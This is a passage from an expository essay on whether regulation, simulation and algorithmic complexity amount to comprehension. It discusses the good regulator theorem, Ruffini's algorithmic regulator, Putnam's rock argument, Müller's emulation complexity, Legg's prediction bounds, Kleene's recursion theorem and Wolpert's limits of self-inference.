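In their setting, B is in one of several states, A responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A regulates well if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its Shannon entropy. According to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the theorem proves that a regulator that achieves the lowest entropy, and is not unnecessarily complex, must be a deterministic function of the system's state, always responding to the same state with the same action.

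To see why, suppose that A sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. A could lower the entropy by always bringing about whichever outcome is already more common overall. If two actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds unnecessary complexity.

Whether such a regulator should be called a model depends on the case. Suppose B has four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3, and A has four actions with the same numbers. First, let the outcome be the remainder when the sum of state and action is divided by 4. If A always chooses action 0, the outcome has an entropy of 2 bits. If A instead responds to states 0, 1, 2 and 3 with actions 0, 3, 2 and 1, the outcome is always 0. A's actions then correspond one-to-one with B's states, so "model" seems a fair word.

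If the outcome is instead the state multiplied by the action, A can keep it at 0 by always choosing action 0. This constant choice is also a deterministic function of the state, so A is a model of B by the theorem's standard, even though its actions carry no information about B.

The theorem has other known weaknesses. It measures good regulation by low entropy, so any predictable outcome counts, and a heating system that holds a room at −10 °C does as well as one that holds it at 20 °C. It also assumes that A knows B's state perfectly, which takes for granted much of what a definition of comprehension should explain. Ruffini reports the criticism that the proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in the title. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* still calls the result "pretty neat", which is fair for a small theorem about entropy, but the result doesn't show that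 control requires comprehension.

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. It applies most cleanly to linear systems whose properties stay constant over time. A controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances if it is to cancel a whole class of them perfectly and keep doing so when the controlled system changes slightly. That copy is a model in a substantial sense, but most everyday control is imperfect. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing around the setting, and Ruffini notes that it lacks the internal model that perfect regulation would require.

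Ruffini's own proposal is to restate the good regulator theorem in terms of description length. The regulator A and the world B are programs that exchange signals for N steps, and x is the record of B's output. In a comparison run, a regulator that sends only zeros takes A's place, and B's output is y. The gap between the two runs is

Δ = K(y) − K(x),

and A is a good regulator of B if Δ is greater than zero. In practice, one could record the temperature of a house with the thermostat on and again with it off, compress both records with the same program and compare the sizes of the files.

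On Ruffini's definition, A contains a model of B if I(a:b) is greater than zero, apart from a logarithmic term, which means that the shared fraction is above zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so if a thermostat contains a model of a house, the house also contains a model of the thermostat.

The main theorem limits how probable any particular pair of programs can be, given the record x:

P(a, b | x) ≤ C · 2^(I(a:b) − Δ),

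where C is a constant that depends on the reference machine. As in Solomonoff's theory, a pair of programs starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(a,b)). All the programs that print x have a combined weight of about 2^(−K(x)). The probability of the pair given x is therefore about 2^(K(x) − K(a,b)), and K(a,b) is K(a) + K(b) − I(a:b). Moreover, K(b) can't be much less than K(y), because B's program is enough to compute what B does when it receives only zeros. Substituting K(y) for K(b) gives an exponent of at most I(a:b) − Δ − K(a), plus a constant, and dropping K(a) only loosens the bound.

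If the gap is 900 bits, a pair that shares 880 bits has a probability of at most C times one in a million, and a pair that shares nothing has a probability of at most C · 2^(−900).

Ruffini concludes that A and B are very unlikely to share little information when the gap is large. The precise claim is that the probability of I(a:b) being k or more bits below Δ is at most a constant times 2^(−k). The version in the journal *Entropy*, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), repeats this claim. But it doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits only the probability of each individual pair. There may be an enormous number of pairs that share little information, so their total probability could exceed the claimed bound.

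Suppose each world in a family prints its own fixed, patternless string of 1,000 bits, unless the first signal it receives is a one, in which case it prints 1,000 zeros. A regulator A that sends only ones turns this noise into zeros, so the gap is nearly 1,000 bits, yet A shares almost no information with any of these worlds. Each pair of A and a world has a probability of no more than about 2^(−1,000), consistent with the theorem. But there are about 2^1,000 such worlds, so the two factors cancel. The worlds' combined probability depends on the length of the part of the program they have in common, and it doesn't shrink as the strings get longer and the gap grows.

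The everyday counterpart is someone who silences a radio by unplugging it. This sharply reduces the complexity of the radio's output, but the person may know nothing about radios except where the plug is.

Ruffini accepts part of this. The paper includes a case in which A and B share almost nothing and still produce a simple output. It also uses the split-string construction to show that comparing two runs can't by itself prove that I(a:b) is greater than zero. The paper says that a good regulator behaves "as if" it were minimising the complexity of the output, but doesn't claim that the regulator contains any mechanism for doing so. The remaining result is a bound on individual explanations, which is correct but much weaker than the claim that good regulators contain models.

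Even a large I(a:b) would not show what A and B share. *The Algorithmic Regulator* interprets the shared information as reusable regularities, such as rules, time constants and setpoints, but the formula doesn't require any regularity. Two systems with copies of the same million coin tosses share a million bits.

Skilful use also doesn't always make the output simpler. An unplayed piano is silent, and silence takes very few bits to describe. A pianist makes the output far more complex, so she is a bad regulator if judged by the sound. Ruffini can avoid this result by scoring the error, which is the difference between the sound and the intended sonata. She then does well, but her score depends on a goal that somebody has to specify in addition to a and b.

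We could combine the two approaches and require both that a supplies most of b and that A can no longer handle B successfully if somebody scrambles the information they share. This would exclude the archive, which never handled B successfully, and the person who pulls the plug, who shares too little information with the radio. But if b is the response table, a clerk who uses the list of 65,536 responses to turn the lamp on and off on request would meet both requirements, even though he may never have heard of prime numbers. He always finds a suitable setting with the list, and he is helpless once somebody shuffles it.

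## When does one system simulate another, and is that enough for comprehension?

The clerk simulates the lamp box by looking up each switch setting in his list. Joosten (2018), in *On the necessity of complexity*, gives a general definition that covers this case. An encoder E translates an input x for B into an input for A, A runs, and a decoder D translates A's result into the one that B would have produced:

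D(A(E(x))) = B(x).

The equation can hold for more or fewer inputs. Suppose somebody films the lamp while a visitor tries 10,000 settings. The film reproduces everything the lamp did, but if the visitor had chosen a different 500th setting, the film would still show the response to the original one. Unlike the film, the clerk's list also covers settings nobody has tried.

Matching B's answers doesn't mean matching the way B arrives at them. If the box tests one divisor after another, nothing in the clerk's list corresponds to the moment when it tries to divide by seven. To match B's states as well, A must keep in step with B, so that for every state s of A that stands for a state of B,

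D(the state A enters after s) = the state B enters after D(s).

A system can match another's responses without matching its intermediate states, or match the states without matching all the responses. The list gives the box's response to every input but reproduces none of its intermediate states, while a film of the box's circuitry shows every state of one run but can't be used to predict any other run.

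### Can a rock run a word processor?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that matching states is far too easy. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument before replying to it. Let B be a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. B has no inputs and alternates between two states, tick and tock. Now take a rock. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Call its conditions during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s₁ to s₇. If we define "tick" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "tock" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock alternates between tick and tock, as B does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. We work out which states the automaton would pass through and assign the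 rock's successive conditions to them.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that somebody who knew such a mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the right picture. If these claims are correct, every rock simulates everything, and simulation can't have much to do with comprehension.

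Chalmers replies that B's rule determines what B would do from any of its states, whereas Putnam's mapping includes only the conditions the rock actually went through. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that the mapping doesn't include. And if B has states that don't occur in this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to the part of the rule that covers them. Putnam has shown only that the rock, like the film, matches a trace of B.

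Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on that weaker result, that over a finite time every open physical system matches the trace of an automaton running its program. Bishop argues against the view that psychological states are computational states, and for that view it is a serious question whether things that never happen can make a difference. The question is easier for comprehension. A trace is not enough, because someone who comprehends the lamp box can say what it would do at a setting nobody has tried.

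But Chalmers himself shows that considering what would have happened doesn't fully rule out the rock. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of conditions, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. A scratch on the surface could serve as a dial. With the dial at 1, the clock's conditions stand for the states in B's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run from some state that hasn't come up yet, and further settings cover other runs until every state of B is included. Whichever state of B the rock is in, it will then go on to the right next one, even in bad weather. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

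As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, his remedy is to divide B's state into several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of A, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

Another remedy is to look at how a system responds to inputs. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, suggests starting a system from many different initial conditions, compressing the records of its behaviour and seeing how much the results vary. On this view, a system is a computer to the extent that it can be programmed. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that relabelling a wall's states cannot create independent outputs, because if one state determines the next, then K(o₂|o₁) is much smaller than K(o₂) for successive outputs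 o₁ and o₂. But the same is true of a deterministic computer that runs without inputs and displays its whole state, so this argument alone would rule out some computers too. The paper also observes that a wall doesn't produce independent outputs in response to distinct inputs, which does distinguish it from a computer.

### Charging for the mapping

Some critics of Putnam object that "being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers does not use this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Algorithmic information theory offers a measure instead, the length of the shortest program that computes the mapping.

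Suppose B has 1,024 states and we want a rock to match a run of 1,000 steps. A table that assigns a state of B to each of the rock's successive conditions has 1,000 entries. Each entry takes 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 states, so the table is 10,000 bits long. (If B never returns to a state, a more efficient code needs only about 8,700.) The table, read from top to bottom, is a list of B's states in the right order, so the mapping already contains the whole computation and the rock is unnecessary.

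A cleverer mapping doesn't make the rock a simulation of B. Let b be B's run and a the rock's history. Since b can be computed from a and the mapping, the mapping can't be much shorter than K(b|a). If the run has no pattern, the mapping must be nearly as long as the full table. If B follows a 500-bit rule, the mapping can shrink to "count the rock's conditions and apply the rule that many times", which takes little more than 500 bits. But b can then be described in little more than 500 bits without the rock, whose history supplies at most a way to count the steps.

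The clock and the dial do no better, because their mapping must give the correct successor for each of B's 1,024 states and therefore contains B's entire rule. For an arbitrary rule, this takes 10 bits for each successor, or 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits.

We can therefore measure what A contributes to a simulation as

K(b) − K(E, D),

the complexity of B's behaviour minus the complexity of the encoder and decoder together. For the rock, this is about zero. If a laptop has B's 10,240-bit rule installed and needs only 300 bits of format conversion, it contributes about 9,900. If the decoder may inspect every part of A, the best possible contribution is simply the mutual information I(a:b), and an archive scores as well as a laptop. The measure is stricter only if the decoder sees nothing but the outputs that A produces when it runs.

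The subtraction matters because even a short mapping can do all the computation. To make a rock simulate the lamp box, we can write the switch setting on it in chalk, wait a moment, read the number back and test whether it is prime. The encoder and decoder satisfy Joosten's equation for all 65,536 settings and may take only 300 bits. But the box's response table also takes about 300 bits to describe, so the rock's contribution is again zero.

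The mapping should be fast to compute as well as short. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess, and asks whether access to the waterfall would make a chess program any faster or simpler. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every continuation might take only 10,000 bits. The decoder for the waterfall could contain that program, but it would never finish, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. Measured by length alone, a real chess machine could contribute at most 10,000 bits, which greatly understates its advantage over a waterfall. Joosten also requires the coding to be "easy", and suggests that this could mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. That criterion excludes nothing for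 a single finite box, so one has to compare actual running times.

### Mappings that are cheap and still look wrong

Geiger and his co-authors give an example that passes both tests. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious circuit compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. A second circuit also compares the first pair, but it computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of it records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that bit by comparing its stored result for the first pair with its final answer. Under this translation, which takes a few bits and a single step, the second circuit implements the first.

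Geiger and colleagues hold that the second circuit implements the first, because every intervention on the first has a corresponding change to the second with the same effect. Many people would say the second circuit doesn't really work like the first. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what we expect of a good explanation.

Their account needs a limit on which translations it allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. The assumptions are roughly that the network already solves the task, is large enough for the algorithm to fit and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. This is Putnam's argument again, in a setting where researchers can inspect and change every part of the system. The mappings are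 hard to find in practice, and even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. But in a network trained on the pairs task, a simple rotation of the values in a hidden layer was enough to reveal the obvious circuit.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that without a restriction there is no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Measuring both in bits would make them comparable. Suppose a simple mapping takes 2,000 bits and gets 1 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, while a complicated one takes 50,000 bits and makes no mistakes. Listing the simple mapping's errors takes about 10,000 · H(0.01), or 810 bits, so its total is about 2,800 bits, far less than 50,000. But these figures again depend on the reference machine.

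### The constant is the price of a simulation

The constant in the invariance theorem is the cost of making one machine simulate another. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (published in 2010), defines the emulation complexity K_U(V) as the length of the shortest string that, placed in front of any further input, makes machine U behave like machine V. Then for every string s,

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

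This cost can differ greatly between the two directions. Let U be an ordinary machine and s a million coin tosses. Müller constructs a rigged machine that prints s when its input is 0, and runs a program for U when its input is a 1 followed by that program. The rigged machine can emulate U with one extra bit, but U can emulate the rigged machine only if it is given all million tosses. Both machines are universal, and nothing in the theory favors either one.

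This rules out exact scores for a single pair of systems, because changing the machine can change the score even when the knowledge being measured stays the same. The technician in the earlier example knows the same amount about the pump in each of the following cases. Her shared fraction was 60 per cent because K(b) was 1,000 bits and K(b|a) was 400. On a machine rigged so that the program 0 prints b whatever other input it receives, K(b) and K(b|a) are both one bit, so her shared fraction is zero. On a machine rigged so that the program 0 prints b only when it receives a, K(b) is 1,001 bits and K(b|a) is one, so her shared fraction is 99.9 per cent.

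Measuring a mapping by its description length has the same weakness. Someone who claims that the rock simulates B can choose a machine with the 10,000-bit table built in, and the mapping then takes one bit to describe. This works only for a run of fixed length. From step 1,001 onwards, each step again adds 10 bits to the description, provided B's behaviour stays patternless. B would need inputs for that, because an automaton with 1,024 states and no inputs must eventually repeat itself. Description length therefore gives a good reason to reject the rock as a simulator of ever longer behaviour, but for one short run it does so only if we refuse to use a rigged machine.

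Müller tried to justify that refusal mathematically. He reasoned that unnatural machines, like the rigged one, are hard to emulate, so we might weight each machine by how easily others emulate it. We feed random bits to some universal computer. After each bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, so the bits produce a random walk from computer to computer. A single 1 leads from the rigged machine to U, but getting back takes about a million particular bits. If the walk settled into long-run frequencies, U would have a far larger share than the rigged machine. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

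The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructs an endless series of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ turns into the next one after i random bits unless all of those bits are zeros. The probability that a walk starting at M₁ follows the series for ever is at least

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29.

A walk can leave M₁ and never return, and every universal computer can reach M₁, so no computer has a positive long-run share. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each member mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

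Some smaller sets of computers do have long-run shares. In one example, every computer in the set must restart as a fixed machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, but the shares then depend on the word and the machine. Müller also shows that no such set can be uniquely natural. If we rename the outputs of all the computers in a set by the same rule, such as swapping the million coin tosses with a million zeros, the computers emulate one another exactly as before. The renamed set is just as good by this standard, although it treats the coin tosses as simple.

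Müller compares renaming to the choice of how to record a physical system. One physicist might list the positions of the particles in a gas before their velocities, and another might do the reverse or use a different format. Each can convert the other's records, but the complexities need not agree. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, though he proves this only for his own method and argues it for others. Exchanging two particular million-bit strings is a very complicated rule only relative to some reference machine, so counting that complexity against it would require choosing a machine, which Müller was trying to avoid.

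### Letting A be the reference machine

For comprehension, it may be better to measure complexity on A itself than on a neutral machine. We could then say that A comprehends B well if K_A(B) is small, meaning that a short instruction is enough to make A behave like B. This fits our experience that explaining a pump takes a sentence for an engineer but an hour for a novice. By this measure a rock does not comprehend a pump, because no instruction makes it behave like one, so its K_A(B) is infinite.

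The choice of machine is no longer arbitrary, since A is the system we are asking about. But we still have to decide what counts as an instruction to A. If one engineer takes instructions in English and an equally good one takes them in a compact technical code, the second will need fewer bits, so their scores aren't comparable. Müller's rigged machine prints a million coin tosses in response to a single bit. If A is that machine, it counts as comprehending the tosses almost perfectly, though it has only memorised them.

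A universal computer with nothing installed does not count as simulating B merely because it can run any program. Somebody has to supply the program, and K_A(B) is then the full length of B's description. Once somebody has installed an emulator for an old games console on a laptop, however, one click starts it. The laptop then matches the console's outputs and internal states, responds correctly to button sequences that nobody has ever pressed, and needs only a short and fast mapping. It meets every condition in this section even though it comprehends nothing about the console or the games.

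### What a perfect simulation leaves out

The owner of a simulation may not comprehend what it runs. A 2009 post on brain emulation in *The New Atlantis* argues that a completely accurate model of the brain would not necessarily lead us to understand the mind, just as a perfect simulation of a falling apple would not necessarily have led Isaac Newton to his laws. A detailed simulation is as difficult to understand as the original.

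Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, running the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist has for a brain. They then analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience, as though nobody knew how it worked.

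In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the processor's transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and have no special connection with any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor, as someone studying a brain might. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. The methods found real structure in the data, but they did not reveal how the processor organises its work.

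The study shows that a perfect simulation and unlimited data don't automatically produce understanding, but it doesn't show that the simulation was useless for that purpose. Engineers understand the 6502 very well, so the failure may lie in the methods. A physicist who commented on the *New Atlantis* post similarly thought that simulated brains would probably improve our understanding of real nervous systems. A simulator lets its user repeatedly stop the system, change one part, run it again and compare the results. An archive doesn't allow this, and running some processes may be the quickest way to learn their outcome. But the user still has to think of the right experiments and recognise what the results have in common.

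Geiger and colleagues suggest that a good account should let us predict what happens in new cases, because we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already catalogued. They imagine a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she has learned the general method, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, the original test didn't show that she had learned the method.

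Suppose the maker of the lamp box releases a seventeen-switch model that works on the same principle. The clerk's list doesn't cover the 65,536 additional settings, but a mathematician who has noticed the primes can fill them in at once. A calculator with a general program for testing primes can do the same, though it may comprehend no more than the console emulator does. Generalising to the new box is therefore evidence of having the right rule, but not of understanding it.

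## Must a system be more complex than what it comprehends, and can it comprehend itself?

A system doesn't have to be more complex than what it fully comprehends, but it can't be much simpler. To see why, take the shortest program that prints a, and follow it with the shortest program that turns a into b. Together they print b, so

K(b) ≤ K(a) + K(b|a) + c₀,

where c₀ is the fixed cost of joining the two programs. Full comprehension in the relational sense means that K(b|a) is no more than a small allowance, c. K(a) must therefore be at least K(b) − c − c₀. If K(b) is a million bits and the two constants add up to 1,000, K(a) is at least 999,000. An exact copy of B would be complex enough.

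The same inequality limits partial comprehension. K(b|a) is at least K(b) − K(a) − c₀, so the shared fraction can't be much more than K(a)/K(b). The pump's control unit has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the technician has a complexity of 5,000. No control unit of that complexity could therefore have a shared fraction above about 20 per cent for her.

The bound applies to complexity, not size. A disk holding a trillion zeros is less complex than a page of coin tosses, so it can't fully comprehend the page.

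### Why a person can comprehend a star

The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms. If recording each atom's position and motion takes 100 bits, and the record has no pattern, the record's complexity is about 10⁵⁹ bits. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms. Even if every one stored 100 bits about the Sun, the shared fraction would be only 10⁻³¹, so nobody comprehends a star in this sense.

But astronomers don't try to. They want to know how gravity, gas pressure, nuclear fusion and heat flow determine what a star does. For this, b can be a set of equations, some tables of measured quantities and the star's mass, composition and age. That might come to 100,000 bits, which a person can learn. An astronomer who has learned it can work out roughly how bright the Sun will be in a billion years, but not where a particular hydrogen nucleus will be in a second.

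Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the contrast between short laws and long states in *Complexity and Intelligence*. If the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down, a program that applies them from the Big Bang onwards and prints everything that happens in every quantum branch would be about 500 bits long. The Earth alone is far more complex, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it in that output. Yudkowsky estimates that specifying the location takes about as many bits as listing the positions of the Earth's atoms.

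On this view, the whole is much simpler than its parts. By the relational definition, a physicist who knew the 500 bits would fully comprehend the universe but would comprehend almost nothing about the state of any star in it. The figure of 500 is a guess, and the argument assumes that nothing happens by chance. If some events are truly random, a full description of the universe has to include their outcomes.

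### Simple predictors and complex sequences

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that a predictor can learn single sequences much more complex than itself, although the basic bound seems to rule this out. For large classes of sequences, the limit nearly holds. Legg's predictors are programs that read the bits so far, guess the next one and always halt. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Legg allows unlimited time, memory and data, and measures the complexity of an endless sequence by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

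A predictor that always guesses 0 is about as simple as a program can be. Yet it learns a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. It gets about half of the tosses wrong and never makes another mistake.

Legg notes that simple predictors can also learn any repeating string. One such predictor finds the shortest block that fits the data when repeated, and guesses that the repetition will continue. If the sequence repeats a block of a million coin tosses, the predictor makes at most a million mistakes, because each wrong guess permanently rules out a block length.

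However, every predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence whose complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. To construct the sequence, we run the predictor with no data and write down the opposite of its guess. We then give it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and so on. The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor and a fixed routine for reversing its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor.

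For the predictor that always guesses 0, this produces endless ones. For the block-finder, if its first guess is 0, it produces a one followed by endless zeros. After a one and any number of zeros, the shortest block that fits is the entire sequence so far, so the block-finder always predicts that the block will start again with a one. It can learn a repeating block of a million coin tosses but not 1000…, on which the predictor that always guesses 0 makes only one mistake.

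Guessing at random doesn't help a predictor, because we can always make the next bit whichever one it assigns a lower probability. The argument fails for Solomonoff's predictor only because no program can compute that predictor, so no program can write out the sequence it would fail to predict.

Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p must have a complexity above n, but its complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. Therefore,

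K(p) ≥ n − constant.

Legg also shows that predictors of about this complexity exist. Suppose a predictor is given h, the number of programs of up to n bits that write endless sequences. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have written one bit more than the data. It then picks one that agrees with the data and uses that program's extra bit as its guess. Once the data are long enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and any of them that still agree with the data are writing the right sequence. For n = 1,000, stating h takes at most about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

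The theorem has limited practical importance because the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can write within 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. A short program can therefore learn any sequence that people could feasibly compute, although it would take impossibly long to run.

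### Where the missing bits come from

These results are consistent with the basic bound because a predictor also reads the sequence it predicts. Suppose the block-finder's program is 500 bits long. Before it reads anything, it lacks the million bits of the repeating block. After one full block, a consists of the program and the data it has read, so K(a) is about 1,000,500 bits, which satisfies the bound. The predictor that always guesses 0 keeps no record of the tosses, so it never comprehends the whole sequence in the relational sense. It correctly predicts only the zeros, which are simple.

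However, data can't make up for a lack of complexity when a predictor has to learn every sequence up to complexity n. The data show which of the h endless sequences the predictor is reading, but not the value of h. Without h, the predictor can't tell how long to wait for programs that may never write another bit. Legg concludes that the extra complexity must be information that nobody can learn by observing the sequence.

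The basic bound therefore limits what A can comprehend with the information it has now. By taking in more information, a person can come to comprehend things far more complex than a newborn's brain. But Legg's theorem limits how general A's method of learning can be, because no simple method works for every sequence.

### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

A deterministic machine that receives nothing from outside can't make anything much more complex than itself, because we can describe anything it makes by giving the machine's initial state, how long to run it and where to look for the product. The complexity of such a closed system can still increase a little, because stating the running time also takes bits. For example, a counter that starts at zero and has reached a patternless 40-bit number is about 40 bits more complex than it was at the start. Yudkowsky's statement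 that the complexity can never increase is therefore slightly too strong.

He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner might look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its complexity can't exceed the program's. A few million random changes to the organisms could quickly raise their complexity, but would probably not improve them.

Some people conclude that an artificial intelligence cut off from the world can't improve itself. A system that can tell whether each program of up to N bits halts must have a complexity of about N bits. A closed system's complexity can't grow, so supposedly the range of problems it solves can't grow either.

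Yudkowsky replies that complexity is necessary for solving such problems but not sufficient. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 states could settle the question for all machines with up to 50 states, so real systems are far below the limit and have much room to improve. Legg's bound likewise gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. A file of a million coin tosses is complex enough to meet that condition for every sequence up to nearly a million bits, but it doesn't predict anything.

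In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone writes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a civilisation spreads across the galaxies and does science for a very long time. The programmer is far more complex than the civilisation, since specifying a particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits. By the relational definition, the programmer also fully comprehends the civilisation, because he has the program. Yet the civilisation could presumably solve problems that he couldn't understand. K measures how hard a system is to specify, which is a poor guide to what the system can do.

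### How a program can contain its own description

Under the relational definition, even a stone fully comprehends itself, since K(a|a) is only the length of a program that copies its input. A stricter requirement is that A have a description of itself that it can use.

This may seem impossible, since the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. But in 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own complete text. An English sentence can do something similar:

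Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The instruction avoids an endless regress by using the same words twice, once as a command and once as text to copy. A program can reproduce its own code in the same way, which roughly doubles its length but adds only a constant to its complexity.

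Kleene's recursion theorem is more general. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). To construct e, let s(y) be the program "run y on its own text, then run whatever program comes out". Let y₀ be the program that turns any text y into f(s(y)), and let e = s(y₀). When we run e, it first runs y₀ on the text of y₀, which produces f(s(y₀)) = f(e), and then runs f(e).

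A programmer can therefore use "obtain your own text" as an ordinary instruction. Such a program could count its own bits or simulate the first thousand steps of its own run.

But having its own text doesn't enable a program to work out everything it will do. Let f turn any program into one that runs it and reverses its yes-or-no answer. By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves the same as f(e). If e answered, f(e) would give the opposite answer, so e must run forever without answering.

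### Predicting one's own choice

Suppose A must announce at noon whether it will turn left or right at one o'clock, and its program makes it do the opposite of whatever it announces. Any announcement will be false, even if A has the complete text of its own program and unlimited computing power. If A tries to find the answer by simulating itself, the simulated A must also simulate itself, and the process never ends. Legg uses the same argument against predictors, but here the predictor and the sequence it predicts are in the same system.

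The argument shows only that no method of self-prediction works for every system. A machine that always turns left can correctly announce that it will. Somebody else can predict what the contrary machine will do, as long as they don't tell the machine. An announcement may also be right when it affects the outcome. If a woman always walks one kilometre more than half the distance she is told she will walk, then telling her that she will walk two kilometres makes her walk two. The contrary machine has only two options and always takes the one that wasn't announced, so no announcement made to it can be right.

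In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert extends the argument to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. He defines an inference device as a physical system with a setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The guarantee must hold in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

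No device can infer its own conclusion, because no setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion no?" If the device concludes yes, its conclusion isn't no, so yes is wrong. If it concludes no, the correct answer is yes.

Wolpert also describes a physical version, in which a computer must display at noon whether the universe will be outside a set of states H at one o'clock. H contains every state that the universe could be in at one o'clock, under the laws of physics, if the display read "yes" at noon. If the display reads "yes", the universe will therefore be in H, and the answer is wrong. If the display reads anything else, the universe will be outside H, provided that different states never merge into one, so the answer is wrong again.

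Giving the computer more time or power doesn't help, and neither does including the correct answer in its program. Wolpert therefore holds that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that enough knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics.

A second device might be able to answer the question that the first cannot. But Wolpert points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) that we can treat all of Laplace's devices together as a single device, and that there is some other question this combined device cannot answer. His earlier paper *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* applies the same kind of limit to human beings, alone or in groups, with or without computers.

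Wolpert also proves that two devices, A and B, can't infer each other if every setup of A is compatible with every setup of B. If they could, A would have a setup that made its conclusion always agree with B's, and B would have a setup that made its conclusion always disagree with A's. Both setups could occur at once, so the two conclusions would have to agree and disagree at the same time.

The theorem rules out guaranteed success at one particular task. Two friends might fail at that task and still know each other very well, so the theorem doesn't imply that two people can't understand each other.

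Inference can also occur without comprehension. In one of Wolpert's examples, every point of a grid has a purple and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its conclusion is the purple particle's spin. If the two spins always match in one row and always differ in another, the purple device infers the yellow one. The particles are correlated, like the electrons in helium, but don't comprehend anything. The impossibility results are convincing because they apply even to such a weak notion of inference.

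### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses Kleene's theorem to show that a computer could simulate the whole universe, itself included. His two main assumptions are that a program can compute how the universe develops from any starting state, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program and add memory as needed. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions.

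Wolpert proves that for any future time, there is a program that, given the initial state of everything outside the computer, eventually halts and outputs the state of the entire universe at that time. That state includes the computer's own memory, whose contents depend on which program it is running. The program therefore needs its own text, which, by Kleene's theorem, it can have.

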